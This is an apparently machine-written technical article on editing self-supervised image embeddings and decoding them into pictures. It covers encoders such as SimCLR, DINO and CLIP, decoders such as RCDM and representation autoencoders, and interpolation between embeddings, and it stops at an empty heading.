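# Editing self-supervised image embeddings and decoding them back into images

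## Self-supervised embeddings and what it means to edit one

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A self-supervised encoder learns to do this from images without human labels. To find out which properties of a picture an embedding captures, researchers can change its numbers and look at the result. The encoder cannot generate a picture from an embedding, so they train a second network, the decoder, to do this. The encoder stays frozen throughout. An edit is any deliberate change to the embedding before decoding, and the edited picture is evidence about the encoder.

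*High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) contains an early example. The encoder, a ResNet-50 convolutional network trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR, turned a photograph of a dog wearing clothes into 2,048 numbers. Bordes and colleagues found the images with the closest embeddings, identified the dimensions that were most often non-zero among these neighbours, and set those dimensions to zero in the dog's embedding. The decoder generated a variety of clothes from the edited embedding, with no dog and no background. Only one dog among the neighbours wore clothes, so the common dimensions encoded the animal and its setting, and removing them left the clothing. Bordes and colleagues also replaced the common dimensions with their values from a photograph of a different, unclothed dog, and the decoder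 generated that dog wearing clothes.

The comparison suggests that this encoder at least partly separates clothing from the animal and the background. Bordes and colleagues described the procedure as simple and heuristic. It worked less well on encoders trained with labels, which discard most of the information they do not need to predict a class.

### Training without labels

One family of methods trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies, or views, of the same image. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each of the N images in a batch yields two views through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For a view i and its partner j, the loss is

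$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where z is the network's output for a view, sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch. The loss falls when partners move together and when all other views move away. The choice of distortions matters a good deal. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without colour distortion a network could match them by their colour histograms and learn little else. DINO, the method of Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, does without the competing views. A student network receives large and small crops of an image, a teacher network receives only the large ones, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output.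 The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, prevent both networks from giving the same answer for every image.

Masked prediction hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents the masked autoencoder (MAE), which removes 75% of the patches, encodes the rest and uses a small decoder to predict the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches only. MAE discards this decoder after training, and researchers later train different decoders for editing. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) presents I-JEPA, which predicts embeddings instead of pixels. From one large context block, it predicts the patch embeddings of typically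 four target blocks, each covering 15 to 20% of the image. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual embeddings, summed over the patches in a block and averaged over the blocks. These target embeddings can omit pixel detail that MAE has to predict. With the same large architecture, a linear classifier on ImageNet reached 79.3% accuracy from I-JEPA's embeddings and 77.2% from MAE's.

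### Which output to edit

During training, view-matching methods usually put a small network, the projector, on top of the main network, the backbone. The loss applies to the projector's output, but people who use the encoder normally discard the projector and keep the backbone's output. In SimCLR's standard form, the backbone outputs 2,048 numbers and the projector reduces them to 128.

Chen and colleagues measured what the projector removes. They trained small classifiers to tell, from either output, which transformation an image had undergone:

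| Task for the classifier | Chance | Backbone | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Clean or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

For this test they gave the projector the same width as the backbone, so the loss is not due to a shortage of dimensions. Training pushes the projector's output to ignore the transformations, but this affects the backbone's output much less. Bordes and colleagues found the same gap when they trained separate decoders on the two outputs of four methods, including SimCLR and DINO. Images generated from a single backbone embedding matched even in the animal's pose and size, while those generated from a single projector embedding varied widely. Editing a projector's output therefore means editing a vector that has already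 lost much of the image's information, and a finding about SimCLR is incomplete if we don't know which output was used.

Vision transformers, the architecture behind MAE, I-JEPA and most newer encoders, add another choice, between one vector for the whole image and a grid of vectors for its parts. They cut the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and compute one vector per patch. DINO's version also computes a class token, a vector that gathers information from the whole image and feeds the projector. For an image 224 pixels wide, the medium-sized model produces a class token of 768 numbers and 196 patch vectors of the same length. The full grid holds 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has colour values, so a faithful reconstruction from the grid is much less surprising than one from the single vector. Each patch vector also corresponds to a position in the image, which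 makes local edits possible, although it takes in information from the rest of the image too.

A model can produce a good single vector for an image but poor vectors for its patches. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the DINO approach to 7 billion parameters in *DINOv3* and found that training large models for a long time degraded the patch vectors, so they added a training phase to repair them.

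### Encoders that learn from text

Much of the evidence on editing comes from encoders that are self-supervised only in a wider sense, because they learn from images paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced along with a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes. SigLIP instead learns to classify each combination of image and text as a match or not, independently of the others in the batch. Siméoni and colleagues class CLIP and its relatives as weakly supervised, since their annotations come from metadata attached to the images.

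CLIP embeddings belong in the subject because the technique was partly developed on them. As Bender, Kunz and colleagues recount in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), unCLIP already generated images from frozen CLIP embeddings, and moved those embeddings to vary a picture or follow a written instruction. But CLIP is trained on images with captions, which name colours, materials and conditions, and training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption. If CLIP's space contains a direction for "dirty", captions may be the reason. A similar direction in DINO would have to come from the images alone, so a result for CLIP doesn't establish the same result for DINO.

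Some newer models combine image-text training with self-supervision. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) combined the image-text loss with captioning, then added DINO-style self-distillation and masked prediction for the last 20% of training. Any of these objectives could contribute to a given property of SigLIP 2's embeddings.

### Directions and the linear hypothesis

A direction is a vector v in embedding space. Moving along it means replacing an embedding z by z + αv, where α sets the size of the step. Researchers obtain directions in several ways, from labelled examples to learned dictionaries, but nearly all such edits lean on one assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In its strict form, it holds that a property corresponds to a fixed vector that can be added to any embedding. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is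 three?*, define it through pairs of images x and x′ that differ in one property only, such as a clean and a dirty version of the same room. For an encoder f, every such pair must satisfy

$$f(x') - f(x) = v$$

with the same v each time. Sonthalia and colleagues call this additive linearity. They keep the name "linear representation hypothesis" for a weaker condition, f(x′) − f(x) = αv, which allows the step to be longer for one image than for another. Linear separability asks for less again, namely that a flat boundary divide the clean images from the dirty ones. It does not imply a common direction. Dirty kitchens and dirty carpets can lie on the same side of a boundary even if the shift from clean to dirty points one way for kitchens and another way for carpets.

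Many encoders behave roughly this way. Few photographs differ in only one property, so Sonthalia and colleagues paired each image that had one value of a property with an image that had the other, choosing the pairs that minimized the total distance. They then computed the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference of the other pairs, with random pairs as the baseline. Across 46 encoders and ten properties, the differences agreed better than chance in 99.1% of tests within one kind of image, and in 52.2% when the direction came from another kind. The change from dog to horse carried over to other kinds of image, such as from photographs to sketches, in 99.3% of cases, but the change from dry to wet did so in 18.3%. In the DINOv3 model they show in detail, the direction from "two" to "three" in handwritten digits did not transfer at all to dots, raised fingers or rendered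 spheres. In CLIP it did, with cosines between 0.13 and 0.26.

Beating chance is only weak evidence for the strict hypothesis, which requires a cosine of 1. DINOv3's cosines for counting within a single kind of image ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. Some of the shortfall comes from imperfect matching, since two digits also differ in slant and stroke width, so these values do not refute the hypothesis. But they also do not justify adding one vector to any embedding, and a direction found in images of kitchens needs to be tested again on images of carpets.

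Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, which mostly covers work on language models, similarly want each claim of linearity to name one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of data. The claim that networks represent all features linearly already has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the survey lists handwritten digits in DINOv2 among the non-linear cases. A weaker claim, that only some features are linear, is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always exclude the feature that failed.

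### Readable, visible, used

Three claims about an embedding need separate evidence: that a property can be read from it, that changing it changes the decoded picture, and that the encoder or a later model uses the edited direction. Discussions of edited pictures often conflate them.

Lee and colleagues define readability exactly. A feature y is linearly represented if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wf(x) + b predicts y to within a stated tolerance, on average over the chosen data. Such a feature need not be visible in the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to encoders including DINOv2 and MAE. The classifiers could recover the usual colour of objects in greyscale photographs, though their training data contained no objects of those kinds.

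Whether an edit is visible in the decoded image depends on the decoder as well as the embedding. Chen and colleagues' classifiers could still tell colour from greyscale images using the outputs of SimCLR's projector, with 97.4% accuracy. Yet when Bordes and colleagues decoded projector outputs, the images appeared to have lost that distinction. The projectors were different, so the two results may not conflict, but a decoder can fail to render something that a classifier would detect. It can also add detail that isn't in the embedding, because it has learned what images usually look like.

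To show that a model uses a direction, one has to intervene on it and observe the effect downstream. An edit to the final embedding comes after the encoder has run, so it cannot show that the encoder relies on the direction. Testing that would require editing an earlier layer and running the remaining layers. A changed picture most directly shows that the decoder responds to the edit, and a classifier that takes the same embedding may respond to different directions. Bender and colleagues examined a classifier, built on DINOv3, that separates freight cars from passenger cars. In a dictionary of features for CLIP embeddings, the dominant feature for these photographs represented "trains", which does not explain how the classifier distinguishes the two.

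### Probes, optimised images and GANs

Linear probing is the standard way to examine a frozen encoder. A researcher fits a linear classifier or regressor to the embeddings and reports its accuracy on new images. That accuracy can be compared with chance, but someone has to choose the property in advance and label examples of it. Decoding can reveal a property nobody thought to label, as with the dog's clothes, but people have to interpret the decoded images by eye.

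Activation maximisation also produces pictures, but it starts from the network's units. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) describes it as synthesising inputs that strongly excite a single neuron or output class. The resulting picture may not resemble any photograph. An edit instead starts from the embedding of a given image, and the aim is to see what changes. Feature inversion is closer to editing because it reconstructs an image from the network's internal values. Early versions adjusted the pixels step by step until the image produced matching values, which *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) considers too slow for real-time analysis.

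Editing an embedding looks most like editing the latent code of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator learns to turn random codes into images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and moving a code along a direction can change a face or a room. By contrast, SimCLR and DINO are trained without reconstructing or generating images, as Bordes and colleagues point out. (MAE is a partial exception, since it learns by predicting pixels.) An edit can therefore push an embedding outside its data support, the region that real images occupy, where the decoder has had no training and its output is hard to interpret. The advantage is that we can use a successful edit to study a network that exists independently of the decoder. Bender and colleagues give this as a reason to freeze the encoder, because if the encoder and decoder are trained together, an edit applies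 to a code learned with the decoder rather than the representation that the existing model computes.

The decoder in many of these experiments is a diffusion model. To train one, researchers mix images with random noise in varying proportions and have a network predict the noise. To generate a picture, they start with pure noise and have the network remove it step by step. If the network also receives each image's embedding during training, it learns to generate pictures that fit a given embedding. Different starting noise leads to different pictures. Bordes and colleagues used this variation to infer what an embedding encodes, since features that stay constant across many samples are likely to be in the embedding and those that vary are likely not to be. The variation also means that a picture generated before an edit and one generated after it may differ only because they started from different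 noise.

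## Turning an embedding back into an image

An encoder gives nearly the same embedding to many different images. A colour image 256 pixels wide and high holds 196,608 numbers, while the backbone of a ResNet-50 outputs 2,048, so the embedding can't preserve every difference between images. Methods such as SimCLR also train the network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph. One embedding therefore has many acceptable decodings. If a dog facing left and the same dog facing right share an embedding, the embedding doesn't determine which way the decoded dog should face.

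A decoder can average the candidates or draw one of them at random. Squared error favours the average. Among all decoders that output a single image for an embedding h, the one with the smallest expected squared error outputs

$$\hat{x}(h) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid f(x) = h\,]$$

where f is the encoder. For the two dogs this is a blurred animal with two faint heads. A sampling decoder draws from the distribution p(x | h) instead, so it produces a left-facing dog on one run and a right-facing dog on another. Each picture is sharp, but one picture alone doesn't show which of its details came from the embedding.

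The earliest methods searched for a single image that matched the embedding. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov and colleagues credit Mahendran and Vedaldi with one such method, which adjusts an image's pixels. Bordes and colleagues explain that these searches tend to produce unnatural pictures because only some of the images that share an embedding look natural, and following the gradient from random noise leads to one that doesn't. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a trained network that inverts the embedding in a single pass. This was much faster and gave better pictures, but it returned only one image per embedding, so it didn't show which details the embedding had fixed.

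### Sampling images from one vector

The representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) of Bordes and colleagues is designed to generate natural-looking images that have the given embedding. This decoder generated the dog's clothes in the experiment described earlier.

At each training step, the frozen encoder computes the embedding h = f(x) of an ImageNet photograph x. The training procedure then mixes x with Gaussian noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a noise level t, to give a noisy image x_t. The decoder receives x_t, t and h, and predicts the noise. In its basic form, the loss is

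$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon,t}\,\big\|\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, f(x))\,\big\|^2$$

where ε_θ is the decoder's prediction. When t is high, x_t contains almost no trace of the photograph, and h is the decoder's main source of information about what the photograph shows. During generation, h stays the same at every step.

The embedding enters the network through the normalisation layers. A fully connected layer first reduces the embedding from 2,048 numbers to 512. Conditional batch normalisation layers in each block then use those 512 numbers to rescale and shift the activations. Bordes and colleagues also tried adding a linear projection of the embedding to the signal for the noise level, but saw no difference. They trained all their decoders without labels.

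They also did not use guidance, a family of techniques that strengthen the condition's influence on the picture. Li, Katabi and He (2023), in *Self-conditioned Image Generation via Generating Representations*, built a newer generator that takes 256-number projector embeddings from MoCo v3, another view-matching method. Guidance raised its Inception Score, a measure of image quality and variety across classes, from 186.9 to 253.4. But guidance usually makes the samples for a single condition more alike, so an analyst comparing them would think the embedding had determined details that guidance had fixed.

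To the extent that the samples follow p(x | h), features that stay constant across them are encoded in the embedding and features that vary are not. But a feature may stay constant without being encoded if it always accompanies an encoded one in the training images. If every photograph of a certain fish shows an angler holding it, the decoder will draw the angler even if the embedding represents only the fish. An encoded feature may also vary across samples because the decoder has not learned to use it.

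Bordes and colleagues found that a decoder can fail to recover information that an embedding contains. They computed DINO embeddings of segmentation masks from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The masks mark the road, cars and other objects in flat colours. An RCDM trained on ImageNet reconstructed the masks poorly. A second RCDM, trained on Cityscapes masks, reproduced them almost exactly, even though it used the same DINO encoder, which was trained only on ImageNet. The embeddings had therefore contained the layout in both cases. They recommend training or fine-tuning the decoder on the kind of image under study.

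On ordinary photographs, the rule agrees with other measurements. When a linear classifier was highly confident about a photograph, all the samples from that photograph's embedding belonged to the same class, but when it was very unsure, the samples did not seem to belong to any single class. Bordes and colleagues also trained an encoder with the view-matching method VICReg, using crops as the only distortion. A linear classifier on its embeddings reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on new ones. The samples suggested that the encoder had relied on colour, because from the embedding of a guitar, the decoder drew pictures with the guitar's colours but not its shape. Chen and colleagues had warned of this shortcut when training omits colour distortion.

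The same approach works on other parts of a network. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, which introduced I-JEPA, froze the model's encoder and its predictor, the network that estimates the embeddings of hidden blocks. It then averaged the predictor's outputs for a block and trained an RCDM-style decoder on the result. The samples agreed on the object part and its pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, and differed in fine detail and background. Some of the block's detail was impossible to predict because the encoder had not received the block, and averaging the patch vectors may have removed more, so these differences don't show that the encoder discards fine detail.

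### Checking samples against the original embedding

Bordes and colleagues tested whether RCDM's pictures have the embedding that produced them by passing each picture through the encoder again. They ranked the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set by their distance from the re-encoded picture and noted the rank of the original photograph, where 1 means that no other image was closer. The mean rank was 1.00 for DINO and 1.16 for SimCLR. For Barlow Twins and SwAV, two more view-matching methods, it was 1.00 and 1.01. For a network trained on labels, it was 5.65.

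The ranks depend on how an encoder spaces its images as well as on the decoder's accuracy. Supervised training packs images of the same class closely together, whereas self-supervised methods of this kind tend to spread them out. An error of the same size can therefore change the nearest neighbour in one space but not in the other, so the figure of 5.65 does not prove that the supervised network's decoder is worse. Measuring distances directly helps somewhat. In the examples that Bordes and colleagues measured for DINO and for SimCLR's projector, the samples lay closer to the original embedding than its nearest neighbour in the ImageNet training set did.

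All of these embeddings came from real photographs, and the test is much less informative about edited ones. If an edit adds a short vector to a photograph's embedding and the decoder draws the photograph exactly as before, the re-encoded picture will still have the original as its nearest neighbour, giving a perfect rank of 1. The test would therefore not detect a decoder that loses small edits altogether. After a large edit, the validation set may contain no image with a similar embedding, and then there is no correct neighbour to find.

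A convincing picture does not show that the decoded vector is the embedding of a real image. RCDM learned to draw natural-looking images, and it does so even for vectors that no image would produce. For example, it gives interpretable pictures for blends of two embeddings. Bordes and colleagues also added a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings of training images and decoded the results. Most of the pictures looked realistic, though they included a two-headed dog and a cross between an elephant and a horse. Oddities like these are at least a warning sign. If the decoder instead drew an ordinary-looking dog as the nearest plausible picture for an impossible vector, nothing in the picture would reveal the problem.

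### What unedited embeddings keep

The effect of an edit is hard to judge without samples decoded from the original embedding for comparison. If the backgrounds in those samples already vary, a new background after the edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. A new pose is more likely to come from the edit if the animal has the same pose in all the original samples.

Bordes and colleagues shifted photographs vertically, zoomed in and out, and removed or changed their colour, then encoded each version and drew samples from its embedding. With the backbones of DINO and SimCLR, the samples reproduced the changes in object scale and background colour, and greyscale photographs gave greyscale samples. The samples did not reproduce vertical shifts, perhaps because a ResNet-50 averages over positions to compute its final vector. Editing such an embedding to move an object up or down would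 probably have no visible effect on the decoded image.

Projectors keep less information than backbones, as the earlier comparisons of pose and greyscale showed, but how much less depends on the method. DINO's projector seems to keep some information about size, since its samples still seemed to change scale when Bordes and colleagues zoomed the photograph. SimCLR's projector also kept some information about the background. Barlow Twins has an unusually wide projector, with 8,192 outputs, and its samples hardly differed from the backbone's except that they depended less on colour. Linear classifiers were 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet when they used projector outputs instead of backbone outputs, which confirms that information is missing but doesn't show what it is.

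The supervised network's embeddings also preserved scale and colour. They held much less information than DINO's about the object's style and the background's content, so there is less background information to edit.

Decoding can also reveal how pixel changes too small for people to see alter an embedding. Bordes and colleagues made small changes to the pixels of a dog photograph, chosen to make a linear classifier label it as a lion. RCDM generated a lion from the supervised network's embedding of the altered photograph. It continued to generate dogs from the SimCLR and SwAV embeddings until the changes were large enough to be visible. The classifier's wrong label alone would not have shown that the attack had moved the supervised network's embedding to a place that RCDM decodes as a lion.

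### Reconstructing from a grid of patches

A grid of patch vectors leaves far fewer candidate images than a single vector, so averaging them does less harm. Allakhverdov and colleagues built a deterministic decoder, which they call a reconstructor, for such grids. The frozen encoder supplies the patch vectors of its last layer. The reconstructor first divides each one by its length,

$$\tilde{f}_{u,v} = \frac{f_{u,v}}{\|f_{u,v}\|_2}$$

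where u and v give the patch's position. Four transformer blocks then process the grid, and further layers enlarge it to the size of the image. Training on 115,000 photographs from the COCO collection minimises the squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones.

The reconstructor is useful for editing because it always gives the same picture for the same grid. Any change in the picture after an edit therefore comes from the edit, whereas two RCDM samples also differ because of their noise. But a single picture doesn't show what other images would fit the embedding, so a blurred area may mean that the embedding doesn't determine the details or that the reconstructor is too weak to recover them.

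Allakhverdov and colleagues normalised the patch vectors to suppress the unusually long ones that are common in CLIP-style encoders, accepting the loss of whatever information the lengths carried. An edit that only lengthens a patch vector therefore cannot change the decoded image. If an edit adds αv to a patch vector, the normalised result approaches v/‖v‖ as α grows, so further increases in α have less and less effect. The normalisation causes this, but an observer might mistake it for a limit in the encoder's representation.

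The reconstructor's main use so far has been to compare SigLIP with SigLIP 2. The two encoders share an architecture, but only SigLIP 2 was trained with captioning and self-supervised objectives. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained reconstructors for both at four resolutions, from 224 to 512 pixels. They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original image's, computed once with a CLIP model and once with a larger SigLIP 2 model. SigLIP 2's reconstructions scored higher at every resolution with both models, and the largest p-value was about 0.0002. The CLIP scores are important because scores from a SigLIP 2 model might be biased towards SigLIP encoders.

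Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives and conclude that training on image-based tasks preserves more of the image. This is plausible, but the training data also differed, since SigLIP learned from English captions and SigLIP 2 from multilingual ones. The scores also measure similarity between CLIP or SigLIP 2 embeddings, so they may miss differences in fine texture.

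Their wider ranking of encoders is harder to interpret because resolution varies along with the training method. The best encoders included InternViT at 448 pixels, SigLIP 2 at 512, and Segment Anything, which was built for outlining objects, at 1,024. Segment Anything outputs 4,096 patch vectors, against 196 for a typical CLIP model. Higher resolution improved reconstruction even within the SigLIP family, where the grid always has as many values as the image has colour values. Having as many outputs as inputs evidently does not make an encoder invertible.

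Like RCDM, the reconstructor has a weakness with unfamiliar vectors. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that its pictures can become inconsistent or implausible outside the data support, and they leave open how well it generalises there. They trained it without using any information about the edits they planned to test, such as swapping colours, so it cannot have learned to produce the expected pictures from examples of those edits.

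### Representation autoencoders

Much sharper reconstructions have come from research on image generation. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, wanted a better space in which to run diffusion models. Their representation autoencoder (RAE) combines a frozen encoder, such as DINOv2, with a trained decoder. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, DINOv2 outputs 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, and the decoder, itself a vision transformer, turns them back into squares of pixels. The training loss is

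$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{L1}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_L\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(\hat{x}, x) + \omega_G\,\lambda\,\mathrm{GAN}(\hat{x}, x)$$

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the remaining symbols are weights. The first term is the absolute difference between pixels. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images cause in another trained network, which comes closer to human judgements of similarity. The GAN term penalises pictures that a further network can distinguish from real ones.

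The last two terms discourage blur. Where the embedding doesn't determine a texture, the decoder scores better by producing one plausible texture than by averaging several. Like the reconstructor, it produces one image per grid, but a sharp detail in that image doesn't prove that the embedding contained it.

Zheng and colleagues measured reconstruction with rFID, which compares the statistics of reconstructed images with those of the originals; lower scores are better. MAE scored 0.16, DINOv2 0.49 and SigLIP 2 0.53, all better than the 0.62 of Stable Diffusion's standard autoencoder. MAE's lead makes sense because it learned by predicting pixels, but a linear classifier did worst on its embeddings, with 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet against 84.5% for DINOv2. An encoder that preserves pixels well may still make object classes hard to identify. A larger decoder also improved rFID from 0.58 to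 0.49 on the same DINOv2 embeddings. Because rFID compares whole sets of images, individual pictures can differ from their originals in colour or texture without affecting the score much.

*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes a decoder that receives DINOv3's features together with a second code for low-level detail. Without the second code, its pictures had shifted colours and incorrect fine textures, which suggests that DINOv3's features lack some information about colour and fine texture. The test is not conclusive, because the decoder was trained with both codes, and one trained on DINOv3's features alone might recover more.

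Earlier layers of the encoder turn out to hold much of the missing detail. In RAEv2, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, add up the outputs of the last K layers. Apart from a constant factor, this is an average, which Calvo-González, Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, write as

$$z = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathrm{LN}\big(E_\ell(x)\big)$$

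Here 𝓛 is the set of chosen layers, E_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ, and LN gives each patch vector a standard mean and spread. The grid keeps its size, so the decoder receives no more numbers than before. Their content changes, though, because late layers mostly represent what is in the image, while earlier ones retain texture and spatial structure.

Summing more layers greatly improves reconstruction. Singh and colleagues report accuracy as PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. The standard RAE reached 18.93 decibels, while RAEv2 with DINOv3-L reached 22.57 with seven layers and 27.03 with 23. The typical pixel error was about 11% of the brightness range for the standard RAE and about 4.5% for the 23-layer version. Linear classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.39% with the last layer to 85.24% with the sum of 23. Combining the layers with a fixed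 random matrix instead of adding them gave almost the same reconstructions. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, measured each layer's contribution and found that the five earliest layers contributed the most.

Averaging 23 layers gives more detail, but the average is less useful for studying an encoder. Classifiers and other models normally take the last layer's output, so an edit to the average shows less about what those models receive. The average also doesn't show which layer represented the edited property.

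Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RPiAE*, go further and fine-tune the encoder, because they argue that a frozen one limits reconstruction and so harms image editing. They add a penalty that keeps the new features close to the original ones. This may suit an editing tool, but the decoded images are evidence about the modified encoder, not the original. Freezing also looks less restrictive than they suggest, since RPiAE reached 21.30 decibels in the comparison by Singh and colleagues, well below the frozen 23-layer average.

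Neighbouring patch vectors in the grid share much of their information. Calvo-González and colleagues trained a linear map to merge each block of 4 by 4 patches, which reduced 256 vectors to 16, and PSNR fell only from 22.74 to 21.45 decibels. Averaging the vectors in each block reduced it to 16.64, because averaging destroys part of what distinguishes them. The shared information makes local edits difficult. If someone changes one patch vector and leaves its neighbours alone, the neighbours may still carry the old content, and the picture will depend on how the decoder combines the conflicting vectors.

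Edited grids also differ from the grids the decoder was trained on. Zheng and colleagues faced a similar problem with grids from a diffusion model, which are never quite like real ones. They added random noise to the embeddings while training the decoder. This improved the FID of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28 but slightly worsened the rFID of reconstructions, from 0.49 to 0.57. Editing is likely to involve the same tradeoff, because training with noise teaches the decoder to produce the same image when the embedding changes slightly, so subtle edits may not appear in the decoded image.

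Random noise does not make a decoder equally tolerant in all directions. Du and colleagues analysed how errors in a grid z affect the picture. Applied to a small edit αv, their approximation becomes

$$\|D(z + \alpha v) - D(z)\|^2 \approx \alpha^2\, v^\top J^\top J\, v$$

where D is the decoder and J is the matrix of its derivatives at z. Two edits of equal length can therefore change the picture by very different amounts, because the decoder is more sensitive in one direction than in the other. A dramatic change in the picture does not show that the property matters more to the encoder, and a faint one does not show that it matters less.

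An experiment by Du and colleagues shows how the choice of decoder affects the picture. They trained a second decoder for the same DINOv3 embeddings, using averages of randomly chosen layers so that it would handle inconsistencies between layers better. On real photographs the two decoders were about equally accurate, at 27.04 and 27.52 decibels. They then gave both decoders the same 50,000 generated grids. Without guidance, the new decoder's pictures had a better FID than the original's, 2.21 against 3.01, even though its rFID on real photographs was worse, 0.42 against 0.18. A decoder's performance on unedited images therefore does not predict how it will handle unfamiliar vectors. An edit that gives the same result through two separately trained decoders is stronger evidence about the encoder than an edit seen through only one.

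### Matching the decoder to the question

RCDM is well suited to studying what a whole-image vector contains, because it can show the range of images compatible with that vector. A deterministic decoder on a patch grid is usually better for following a change in one part of a particular image.

| Decoder | Input | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCDM | One vector | Which features stay fixed across samples and which vary | The effect of an edit from a single pair of pictures with different noise |
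| Squared-error reconstructor | Last-layer patch vectors, scaled to unit length | The effect of an edit without random variation | Alternative images for the same grid, or any effect of vector length |
| RAE | Last-layer patch vectors | Local effects of an edit in a sharp picture | Whether a fine detail came from the embedding or the decoder |
| RAEv2 | Patch vectors averaged over several layers | Colour and texture that earlier layers retain | Which layer represents an edited property |

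## Interpolating between two embeddings

To interpolate between two images, researchers encode both, compute a series of vectors from one embedding to the other, and decode each vector. The decoded images often change smoothly. Several groups have taken this as a sign that the encoder arranges images in an orderly space, but the smoothness can also come from the decoder or its noise.

### Straight lines and arcs

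Linear interpolation follows the straight line between two embeddings z₀ and z₁:

$$z_s = (1-s)\,z_0 + s\,z_1$$

where s runs from 0 to 1. Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which *There and Back Again* (2024) credits to Shoemake, follows an arc instead:

$$z_s = \frac{\sin((1-s)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(s\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. If they have the same length, every vector on the arc has that length too.

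Vectors on the straight line are shorter. For two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the midpoint has length

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(z_0+z_1)\right\| = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

The midpoint of two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c has length √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.77 when c = 0.2. If the decoder was trained only on embeddings of length 1, it has never received such a short vector, and its output may reflect the unusual length as well as the blend. The problem almost disappears for similar images, since the length is 0.97 when c = 0.9.

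Dividing the midpoint by its length restores it to unit length and gives exactly the midpoint of the arc. Rescaling every point on the line this way traces the same arc as slerp, but at a slightly uneven pace. A quarter of the way along, the rescaled line has turned 17.0° from z₀, while slerp has turned 19.6°. Rescaling is unnecessary if the decoder normalises its input. It is also less clearly right for embeddings whose lengths vary widely, since a shorter midpoint may still be within the usual range.

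Rescaling the midpoint corrects only its length, and there may still be no images in that direction. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured CLIP embeddings of photographs from the COCO collection before normalisation. The embeddings' distance from their mean averaged 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and none were close to the mean. They therefore form a thin, hollow shell around the mean, which is about 7.1 from the origin.

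Because of this offset, a linear midpoint can remain inside the shell even after rescaling. Suppose two photographs' embeddings differ from the mean in directions at right angles to each other and to the mean. Their linear midpoint is 5.4 from the mean, about five standard deviations closer than a typical photograph. Rescaling it to the length of the original embeddings increases the distance only to 6.4, which is still nearly three standard deviations too close. A path that stays on the shell has to rotate around the mean instead of the origin. Levi and Gilboa's variant of slerp allows this by subtracting a multiple of the mean from both embeddings, interpolating, and adding it back.

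The usual argument for slerp comes from interpolating a diffusion model's noise. *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that slerp assumes vectors drawn from a normal distribution. In high dimensions, such vectors all have nearly the same length and surround the origin evenly, neither of which is necessarily true of an encoder's embeddings.

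### Choosing the noise

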